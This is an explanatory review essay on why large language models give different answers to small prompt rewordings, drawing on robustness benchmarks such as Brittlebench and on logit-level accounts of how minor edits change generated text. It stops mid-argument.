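# Brittleness of large language models to small prompt rewordings, and why generation is harder to make robust than classification

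## What it means for a model to be brittle to rewording

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Most requests can be worded in many ways, and the model's answer often depends on which wording the user chooses. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for how much a model's outputs or scores vary across versions of a prompt that should all get the same response. A model with high prompt sensitivity is brittle.

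An example from 2022 shows how little it can take. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, a robustness test for code-writing models, gave a model named InCoder-6B the opening lines of a Python function, `test_distinct`, and had it write the rest. The description in the prompt said to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not" (the slip at the end is in the original). InCoder-6B completed the function correctly:

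`return len(set(data)) == len(data)`

Turning a list into a set discards duplicates, so if the set is as long as the list, there were no duplicates to discard. The researchers then paraphrased the description by back-translation, which means running it through machine translation into another language, German by default, and back into English. It now said to "see if all numbers differ from each other". The model wrote:

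`return len(set(data)) != len(data)`

This version returns True exactly when the list contains a repeat, the opposite of the request. The function's name and the worked examples under the description had not changed. One of those examples shows that the list 1, 5, 7, 9 should return True, so the second program contradicts its own prompt. The paraphrase is, if anything, better English than the original. InCoder-6B is very old by 2026 standards, and a single failure doesn't show how often such failures happen, but this one is a clear example of brittleness to rewording.

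### From prompt to output

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the phrase "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete, so each token it writes becomes part of the input for every later one.

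The decoding method is the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33% of the time. The temperature setting adjusts these probabilities before the draw by dividing the model's raw token scores by a chosen number. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a temperature approaching 0 amounts to greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values bring the tokens' probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.58.

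Greedy decoding is deterministic, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so the same prompt yields the same output. If rewording the prompt changes the output, the rewording caused the change. With sampling, two runs of an identical prompt can differ, so a difference between two wordings might be due to chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) decoded deterministically for this reason in *Same Question, Different Answers*, a study of paraphrased questions.

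### Edits, rewordings and two kinds of task

An edit is any small change to a prompt that should not change the right answer, such as a typo, an extra space or a formatting change. A rewording, or paraphrase, is an edit that puts the same request in different words, like the back-translated description above.

We need a way to tell whether a rewording should leave the right answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test, under which a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains all the information needed to reach it. This test suits questions with one expected answer. A natural extension to requests with many good answers is to require that the same set of outputs remain acceptable.

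An example from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between rewording a prompt and changing the task. The original prompt is for a blog post of at least 400 words on getting a good night's sleep. One variant is for a "blog-style article" on the same subject with the same minimum length, which is just a rewording. Another variant changes the length to "around 450 words", so a 700-word post that was fine under the original is now wrong. Dong and colleagues have good reason to test both, since they want to know whether a model copes with a family of similar requests. But the second variant is a new task, so a different response to it is not a sign of brittleness.

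The kind of task matters as much as the kind of edit. Take a short product review:

*The kettle boils fast and looks good, but the lid came loose in the second week and the shop would not take it back.*

In a classification task, the output comes from a fixed list of labels. Examples include multiple-choice questions and questions such as "Is this review positive or negative?" A language model can do this with a single comparison. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt contains the sentence to be classified, and the comparison is whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next token.

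A user might ask a model whether a review is positive or negative, which is a classification task, or ask it to "Summarise this review in one sentence," which is a generation task. The output of a generation task is a free sequence of words or code, so many different outputs can be right. Both requests are easy to reword, for example as "Would you call this review positive or negative?" and "Give me the gist of this review in one sentence." The model should treat the reworded requests the same way as the originals, but what counts as the same treatment is much less obvious for the summary than for the classification.

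### Which changes are failures

Suppose the first summary prompt produces "Quick, attractive kettle, but the lid came loose within two weeks and the shop refused a return." The reworded prompt produces "The buyer liked the kettle until its lid worked loose, and then could not return it." The summaries share almost no wording, so a program that compared the two strings would report a large change, but the difference wouldn't matter to a reader.

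Suppose the reworded prompt produces "The lid came loose, but the shop took the kettle back." This shares more of its wording with the first summary than the harmless version did, but it is false, so the change of meaning is a failure. Some changes of meaning are acceptable. A summary that mentioned the kettle's speed but not its looks would say something slightly different from one that mentioned its looks but not its speed, and either would do.

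The quality of a response can also change while its meaning stays the same. The second summary could be completely accurate and still break the instruction by running to three sentences. If it was accurate but clumsy, only some graders would mark it down.

So the exact text, meaning and quality of an output don't always change together. In the InCoder example, all three changed when a single different operator reversed the meaning of a working function and broke it. But a loop that compared every pair of numbers would pass the same tests as the correct one-line version while sharing almost no text with it.

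In classification, a change in the output's text usually changes its meaning and correctness too, as when "positive" becomes "negative". But scoring can still introduce errors. If the correct label is "positive" and a model answers "favourable", a scoring program that accepts only the string "positive" will mark the answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching and similar shortcuts, which miss correct answers phrased in unexpected words.

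How much variation to tolerate also depends on the use. Faghih and colleagues accept that variation can be harmless or even welcome in summaries and creative writing, but want the answer to stay the same across rewordings when somebody will act on it. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), on medical models, is likewise about unintended sensitivity, meaning cases where the output should have stayed the same because the prompt's meaning did.

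### The same average, very different models

Once evaluators can judge whether an output succeeds, they have to combine the results, and the obvious way of doing this loses a lot of information.

Two hypothetical models are tested on five versions of the same ten tasks, with each task worded differently in each version. Model A solves the same eight tasks in every version and never solves the other two. Model B fails two tasks in each version, but a different two each time, so it fails each task exactly once.

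| Set of wordings | Tasks Model A fails | Tasks Model B fails | Score of either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10 | 1, 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 9, 10 | 3, 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 9, 10 | 5, 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 9, 10 | 7, 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 80% |

Most benchmarks report the original score, which is the score on the unedited prompts. Both models would have an original score of 80% whichever of the five sets the benchmark's makers had published as the official one.

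Accuracy under perturbation is the average score over the edited prompts, with each prompt counted separately. Both models get 40 of the 50 prompts right, so both score 80% here too. Searching for an unusually bad set of wordings doesn't distinguish them either, because there isn't one.

The worst-case score uses the model's lowest result on each item across all tested versions of its prompt. When outputs are graded right or wrong, an item counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. Model A's worst-case score is 80%, and Model B's is 0%.

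These two models are in fact the extremes. If each item has *m* versions and the average accuracy over all of them is *a*, the worst-case score *W* must satisfy

1 − *m*(1 − *a*) ≤ *W* ≤ *a*

Suppose each item has *k* versions, *A* is the average success rate over all prompts, and *W* is the share of items on which the model succeeds on every version. Then *W* is at most *A* and at least 1 − *k*(1 − *A*), or zero if that expression is negative. The upper limit holds because an item that counts towards *W* has succeeded on all its versions and so contributes fully to the average. The lower limit holds because one failed prompt can keep at most one item out of *W*. With five versions and an average of 80%, *W* can be anything from 0% to 80%.

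Model A is not necessarily better for every user. A programmer who can run the code, see it fail and rephrase the request might well prefer Model B, which can do all ten tasks, because Model A fails tasks 9 and 10 however they are worded. Someone who asks once and relies on the answer has the same chance of success with either model on a random task in a random wording. Model A's advantage is that it always fails on the same tasks, so its users, unlike Model B's, can learn what not to ask.

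Real models fall in between. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with around eight paraphrases per problem. Its accuracy fell modestly, from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.7% averaged over the different versions of each problem. It got 70.0% of the problems right in every version, so it failed at least one paraphrase of about a quarter of the problems it had solved as published. With that many versions, an average near 90% was compatible with a worst-case score anywhere from below 20% to about 90%. GPT-4.1's 70.0% therefore puts it well short of Model A, though much closer than it might have been.

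Some of that gap may come from paraphrases that changed the problem's meaning. Human annotators agreed with the researchers' automatic check of equivalence on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, and under worst-case scoring, one garbled paraphrase can make the whole item count as a failure. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter check, which raised agreement to about 97.7%, but a substantial gap remained.

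Real models can also behave like Model B in that no wording is bad for every task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) studied four models using prompt templates, which are fixed wordings into which the tester inserts each example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A common remedy is to try several phrasings and keep the one with the highest score, but that phrasing will still be the wrong one for some of the examples.

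### Ordinary users, not attackers

A worst-case score reports a model's worst result among the versions that somebody wrote down and tested, and a determined attacker could find worse ones. Wang and colleagues excluded from ReCode any attack that uses the model's responses to search for damaging edits, partly because such edits are hard to keep natural and partly because the search takes a lot of computation. A large, separate literature on attacks covers prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. It also covers cases like one in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), where a malicious user adds noise to a fake news story to get it past a detector.

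The subject here is the prompt variation that well-meaning people produce unintentionally. They make typos, paste in stray spaces, and phrase things as they would to a colleague, unaware that another phrasing would have worked better. Faghih and colleagues point out that language proficiency, cultural background and dialect all affect how people phrase a question, so a brittle model may serve some users worse than others who want the same thing.

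## How much current models change when a prompt is edited

By 2024, researchers had shown that small edits could change scores a great deal, though on models that are now old. According to Romanou and colleagues, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that changing a prompt's casing, spaces or separators had significant effects. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks. The choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks that were tested for significance.

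Changing one word in a prompt sometimes changed a model's success rate sharply. Flan-T5-XL succeeded 19% of the time when instructed to write a word that "excludes" a certain letter, and 81% of the time when "lacks" replaced "excludes". The same change lowered the success rate of Flan-T5-large, a smaller model from the same family, from 54% to 12%.

Brittlebench is a broad test of whether newer models are still sensitive to small prompt edits. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released it in March 2026 and revised it that October. They tested two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six downloadable models from the Llama and Qwen families. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

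### What Brittlebench changes

The researchers started from eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two require longer answers: a Python function in HumanEval and the solution to a word problem in GSM8K.

They then made four kinds of edits to the prompts. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most damaging edit of each kind.

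| Group | Edits | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, and dropped, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.42 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 21.61 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 14.78 |
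| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluators use to save money. It might well do better with more time to think.

GPT-5, this time acting as a judge, checked whether edited prompts kept the information needed to reach the original answer. It examined 2,400 prompts containing the four word-level edits most likely to do damage, and found that all but five (99.8%) kept it. The five failures came from edits to crucial words, such as a split in the phrase "greater than". Human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases.

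GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases, which the 99.8% figure doesn't cover. Three annotators rated them separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

A prompt can also pass this check and still be heavily garbled. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which is much worse than most people's typing. The word-level losses therefore show the effect of heavy noise more than what a typical user would see.

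### Noise does more damage than paraphrase

The table lists only the worst edit in each group, so its losses are larger than those from a typical edit. Claude Opus 4.5 lost its 6.49 points when the researchers inserted random runs of spaces. It lost 4.28 points to typos and 0.19 to extra spaces around punctuation, and its average loss over all six word-level edits was about 3.2 points. GPT-5's average loss was about 5.5 points.

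Romanou and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from one small model and one unusual edit. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.48% to 21.87%. When the prompts also included worked examples, the same edit lowered it from 33.13% to 10.67%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model probably sometimes failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. *Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the reported sensitivity to scoring problems of this general kind.

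Paraphrases did far less harm. Seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less to the worst type of paraphrase, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved with all three types. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be more robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. If the second explanation is right, the results may not apply to human users, whose rewordings are less tidy.

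GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 5.66 points. The loss varied a lot between benchmarks. Repeatedly resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points, compared with 0 to 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The average loss can be small even when many answers change, as happened with GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. A benchmark such as RobustAlpacaEval, which compares a model's results across versions of the same request, can detect changes that the paraphrase column above would not show.

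Edits also affect which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six downloadable models on each task before and after every edit, and a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases, including cases where two nearly tied models swapped places. They measured how far the order moved with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When the prompt had no worked examples, the correlation was 0.91 for edits to the spaces around punctuation but only 0.63 for edits to the line breaks at the ends of the prompt. Two evaluators whose prompts differ only in these line breaks could easily rank the same models differently.

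Real prompts often contain more than one flaw. When the researchers made pairs of edits to the MMLU prompts given to Qwen3-8B, some combinations cut accuracy by about 45%, far more than any single edit did. The order of the edits also affected accuracy.

### Thinking aloud helps a little

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might help it notice a typo and work out what the user meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most damaging word-level edits.

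Without chain-of-thought, editing the prompts lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With chain-of-thought, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points, which is about a seventh smaller. GPT-5 also graded the written reasoning slightly lower on edited prompts, so the edits seem to affect the reasoning too.

These drops are smaller than in the main results, where the same three edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.28 to 6.49 points. The starting accuracy is also much higher, at 92% instead of about 79%. One likely reason is that the researchers seem to have pooled all the questions here, which gives large benchmarks more weight. They also left out questions where their program could not extract an answer. If this explains much of the difference, some of the loss in the main results came from badly formatted answers rather than wrong choices.

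### Separating hard questions from brittle answers

Two models can have the same average loss even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks under different wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate these patterns by splitting the variance of the results.

Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. *D* stands for the item and *P* for the version of its prompt. Then

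Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

E_P[*Y* | *D*] is the model's success rate on one item across all its versions. The first term measures how much those success rates differ between items, which reflects item difficulty. The second term is the variance among versions of the same item, averaged over all items, which reflects prompt sensitivity. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

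For an item with success rate *p*, the variance among its versions is *p*(1 − *p*). Models A and B both averaged 80%, so each has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A's success rate is either 1 or 0 on every item, so the variance among versions is zero and its brittleness score is 0%. Model B's success rate is 0.8 on every item, so the variance among versions is 0.16, equal to the total variance, and its score is 100%.

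Doubling the second term gives the probability that two randomly drawn versions of the same item get different grades. A model with 80% accuracy and a brittleness score of 50% has a second term of 0.08, so two versions of an item would get different grades 16% of the time.

In Brittlebench, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The larger Llama models were also sensitive, so size alone did not solve the problem. MMLU and GPQA had brittleness scores above one half, while item difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks.

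"Half of the variance" does not mean "half of the errors". A model that gets 99% of prompts right would still have a brittleness score close to 100% if its few failures fell on different items, because hardly any item would be consistently hard for it. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

A second problem is that Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Their full derivation has a third term for differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, but one run isn't enough to estimate it. They assume this term is negligible and describe the prompt term as an upper bound, since it includes any randomness between runs. The score also depends on the choice of edits, and a harsher set would raise it for every model. Finally, the score doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another.

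### Code and worked solutions

The HumanEval and GSM8K results let us compare generation with classification within one study, but only for two models. The main multiple-choice results use the worst edit in each group, while the HumanEval and GSM8K results use the group's average, so the published figures aren't directly comparable. Averaging the multiple-choice losses in the same way gives a fairer comparison. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative number is a gain.

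| Model | Group of edits | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Word-level | 2.5 | 36.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Padding | 4.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Augmentation | 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Word-level | 3.8 | 45.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Padding | 3.2 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Augmentation | 1.4 | 7.4 | −11.8 |

Ten of the twelve generation results are worse than their multiple-choice counterparts, several by a wide margin. On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%.

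That collapse happened simply because the models copied the noise from the prompt into their programs. Romanou and colleagues give the example `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which contains the right idea but can't run. A model can still choose the right answer to a garbled multiple-choice question, but a stray space inside a variable name breaks a program.

It is also doubtful that the edited HumanEval prompts still made the same request. They contain code, and an edit that splits words in the code changes what the model has to complete. The 99.8% check covered six benchmarks, apparently the multiple-choice ones, so it is not evidence that the HumanEval edits preserved the request.

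GSM8K is more informative, because a misspelled word in a solution doesn't make the final number wrong. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 65.05% to 20.47% with padding, and the researchers saw no obvious corruption in its output. But Llama 3.3 70B lost about as much on GSM8K as on multiple choice, and gained almost 12 points from augmentation. A model that improves that much when a persona or an emotional phrase is added was probably performing below its ability on the original prompts. These results support the view that generation can be much more fragile than classification, but they depend too much on the model and the set-up to show that it always is.

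They also leave out paraphrases. Older results from Mizrahi and colleagues give some indication of how much paraphrasing matters. They measured how consistently models ranked across different wordings of an instruction, using Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on LMENTRY, where many tasks ask for a short piece of writing such as a rhyming word, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the classification and multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Hard.

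Rewording changed the rankings more on the writing tasks. But the researchers tested only their 11 largest models on BIG-bench Hard, compared with 16 on LMENTRY, and they added an example of the answer format to the BIG-bench Hard prompts. Either choice could have made the BIG-bench Hard rankings more stable.

### Open-ended requests

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied longer outputs on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and logic puzzles, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus answered them all. xAI's Grok 4 Fast then acted as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) and scored each answer from 1 to 100.

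The spread (standard deviation) of the scores was 14.15 points for logic puzzles, 12.96 for code, 9.13 for creative writing and 8.71 for health questions. This ordering makes sense if one mistake in a puzzle or program ruins the answer, while two different stories can both be good.

The size of the spread is harder to trust, for three reasons. First, many of the variants were not plain rewordings. Two of every ten surrounded the task with irrelevant facts or stories, and another two made the request vaguer, which can reasonably lead to a different answer. Second, the judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, which guaranteed some spread whatever Qwen-Plus wrote. Third, Qwen-Plus answered each prompt only once, so the spread also includes any variation it would have shown if given the same prompt repeatedly.

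Xie and colleagues also found that instructions with higher average scores had less spread, and they call this a scaling law. A linear fit to the spread accounts for about 70% of the variation in average scores. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because eleven scores capped at 100 can't average 95 and also differ widely.

In medicine, a changed answer could harm a patient. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. One example describes a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing and a productive cough. The model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and answered in the requested format. When the question's vocabulary changed, it gave the same diagnosis but broke the format. When the sentence structure changed, it wrongly chose pulmonary edema.

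The overall results from June 2026 are milder than this example. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the original prompts to about 96% after vocabulary changes and 93–95% after structural ones. Alkaeed writes in the abstract that models "often break down under syntactic reordering", which is strong wording for a loss of around five points. The study also used only 100 samples for each type of edit, and its models included GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, which are far behind current ones. It is a reason to test medical systems carefully, but it provides little evidence about how today's systems would perform.

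### A null result from 2026 models

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes a paraphrase check on models released that year. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, poses small practical dilemmas. In one, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of water where a healthy Labrador is standing, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The researchers wanted to know how often models choose the dog even though only the e-reader is in danger.

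To test whether the wording of a study's prompts had influenced its results, researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts. Two other models checked the rewrites for equivalence, and 262 passed. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times. The rate of choosing the person or animal fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 5.6 for Jev 1.13, and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash. The 95% confidence interval for each change included zero.

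This result suggests that the benchmark's conclusions don't depend on its exact phrasing, but it is weaker evidence that the models are robust. The interval for Jev 1.13 ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a substantial effect could have gone unnoticed. The rates are also averages, so individual choices could have flipped in both directions and cancelled out. The researchers say that the check doesn't rule out an effect from other rewordings.

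The researchers repeated the prompts, so they could measure how much models vary when nothing changes, which Brittlebench does not show. Given the original wording four times, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each contradicted themselves at least once on more than a third of the prompts. If the researchers had asked only once per wording, they could easily have mistaken many of those reversals for an effect of the paraphrase.

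### Whether people are brittle too

Survey designers know that the wording of a question affects how people answer it too. If human answers shifted as much as a model's, brittleness would look less like a defect. To find out whether they do, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave human annotators and five downloadable models the same instructions, with the same edits. The tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it, which both require judgment.

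For each text, they compared the distribution of answers under the original instruction with the distribution under an edited one. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, so people at first appear more brittle than models.

The sample sizes explain most of this. Each version of a text had ten human answers but 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. One edit only added the word "or" to the list of labels, which should have had almost no effect. The models' divergences were 0.10 or less, but the human divergence was still 0.31 for offensiveness and 0.32 for emotion. Noise alone therefore appears to produce a divergence of about 0.3 in the human data.

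People hardly reacted to most edits. Their divergence varied between edits with a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the models. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels left human divergence at 0.32, while Mixtral-8x7B's divergence was 0.48 for that edit and 0.10 for the added "or".

People's answers were not completely stable. Significance tests found that five of the nine edits shifted their offensiveness ratings and three shifted the emotion labels they chose. Several of these edits replaced the labels with different ones, so it was reasonable for people to answer differently. But typos in the emotion labels also affected people's answers, as did a request to be careful, though that request barely affected the models.

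## How a small edit turns into a different output

A user might misspell "review" as "reveiw" in the request "Summarise this review in one sentence". The model's vocabulary probably has a single token for the correct spelling, but the misspelling has to be split into several smaller tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a stack of layers updates each token's hidden state using those of earlier tokens. The typo therefore changes the hidden states at its own position and at every later one. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probabilities.

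Almost any edit therefore shifts the probabilities a little. Under greedy decoding, the shift changes the output only if a different token becomes the most probable. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had 0.33. The gap between their logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, about 0.29, so an edit that raised the logit of "the" by 0.3 more than that of "all" would change the output. The token "that" had a probability of 0.08, so an edit would need to close a gap of 1.7 for it to be chosen.

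Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write this condition out. If *z* is a token's original logit and Δ*z* is the change in it, a rival token *v* overtakes the top token *t* exactly when

Δ*z*(*v*) − Δ*z*(*t*) > *z*(*t*) − *z*(*v*)

The outcome depends on how a disturbance changes the gaps between logits, not on its overall size. Raising every logit by the same large amount leaves the choice of token unchanged, but a tiny change to one logit can decide the choice when the top two are tied.

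Du and colleagues tested this without editing any prompts, by running the same models in two number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. On 100 GSM8K problems, the small model TinyLlama-1.1B wrote different text in the two formats 59 times. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the outputs split, compared with 5.9 in the outputs that matched. The accumulated rounding error in the hidden states was about the same in both groups. When they recomputed the final logits more precisely, but only where the gap was below 0.001, the number of identical outputs rose from 41 to 63. Because they intervened only on the near-ties, this is good evidence that these caused many of the splits.

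Edits disturb a model's output much more than rounding does. Rounding typically changed a TinyLlama logit by about 0.026. When Liu and Chu (2026) switched between equivalent question templates in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, the log probability of the correct answer moved by an average of 2.49 in Qwen1.5-4B, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 12. The two figures come from different models and measure slightly different things, but an edit can clearly change the model's top choice even when it has a comfortable lead.

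In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) found that changes to the input altered classification predictions more often under sampling than under greedy decoding. They infer that the sensitive examples had labels with similar probabilities. Sensitivity was also negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.88 under sampling and −0.55 under greedy decoding), but hard questions could produce both close probabilities and wrong answers. The input changes were also not required to preserve meaning.

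### One different token becomes many

When the task is to label a review "positive" or "negative", the model makes only one choice. In a generation task, each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step. One of the kettle summaries began with "Quick" and another with "The". After "Quick", the model is likely to continue with more adjectives, and after "The" it has to supply a noun. The edit therefore affects later tokens directly, through the prompt, and indirectly, through the words the model has already written.

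*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) added tiny random changes to the numbers representing a prompt and tracked the model's hidden states as it generated text. The original and altered runs moved apart in jumps rather than steadily. Greedy decoding would explain this pattern, since both runs receive the same new token at each step until their choices differ. Jaca and colleagues describe the behaviour as chaotic, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the rate at which nearby runs separate during generation as not yet measured.

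A longer output gives an edit more chances to change something. If the edit has an independent 1% chance of flipping each token choice, the chance that an output of *n* tokens differs somewhere is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Tokens in the output | Chance of at least one difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A one-label answer would change 1% of the time, and a 100-token answer would differ somewhere 63% of the time.

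The 63% figure illustrates how risk can build up and is not an estimate for any real model. It assumes that the decisions are independent and that each has the same 1% risk, but real risks vary between tokens and prompts. If half of all prompts had a 2% risk per token and the other half had none, the average risk would still be 1%, but only 43% of 100-token answers would differ. If the same 1% of prompts accounted for every flip, only 1% of answers would differ. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the independence assumption, because its analysis suggests that errors at different positions are correlated.

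Measurements of rounding effects show that the risk of divergence builds up with length. Two studies looked at speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having the main model check several drafted tokens at once. In theory this leaves greedy output unchanged, but in practice it alters the rounding. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), 32% of outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. The risk was therefore about 0.6% per token over the first 64 tokens and 0.8% over the next 64, which happens to be close to the 1% in the example. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), only 6% of outputs diverged within 100 tokens, or about 0.06% per token. The second study used a format that rounds more finely, but other differences between the set-ups could also matter.

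Models that reason at length may be especially prone to this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Du and colleagues found that exact agreement was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in reasoning-tuned models than in instruction-tuned models of the same size.

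### The Taylor-expansion account

None of this explains why two prompts with the same meaning produce such different probabilities in the first place. Liu and Chu approach that question by treating the model as a mathematical function. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer. The remaining layers turn a hidden state into the log probability of a chosen next token *y*, written log π(*y* | *h*). A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how a function changes from its slope at a known point:

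log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | *h*₀) · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The gradient, ∇log π, records how quickly the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state. The product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the change in log probability is at most about

‖∇log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

Liu and Chu found that this limit is not close to zero, so it doesn't force the two prompts to give *y* nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. The same trend appeared in all 11 models they tested, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families and had at most 4 billion parameters. The main tests used 12 templates and 500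 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets.

Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained drew images of the same class together through much of the network. I would not put much weight on that contrast. They rescaled the image classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this rescaling. If a language model's vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if their directions don't change.

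A bigger weakness is that the change may be small even when the limit is high. The effect of a shift in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its length, and the limit ignores direction. In Du and colleagues' rounding experiment, for example, the size of the hidden-state error did not distinguish the steps that flipped from those that didn't. The expansion is also most reliable for small shifts, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors in a function this complex.

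They offer two further pieces of evidence. The first is that, within each model family, models with a higher average limit also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two versions of a question get different grades. This is weak support, because each family included only two or three models.

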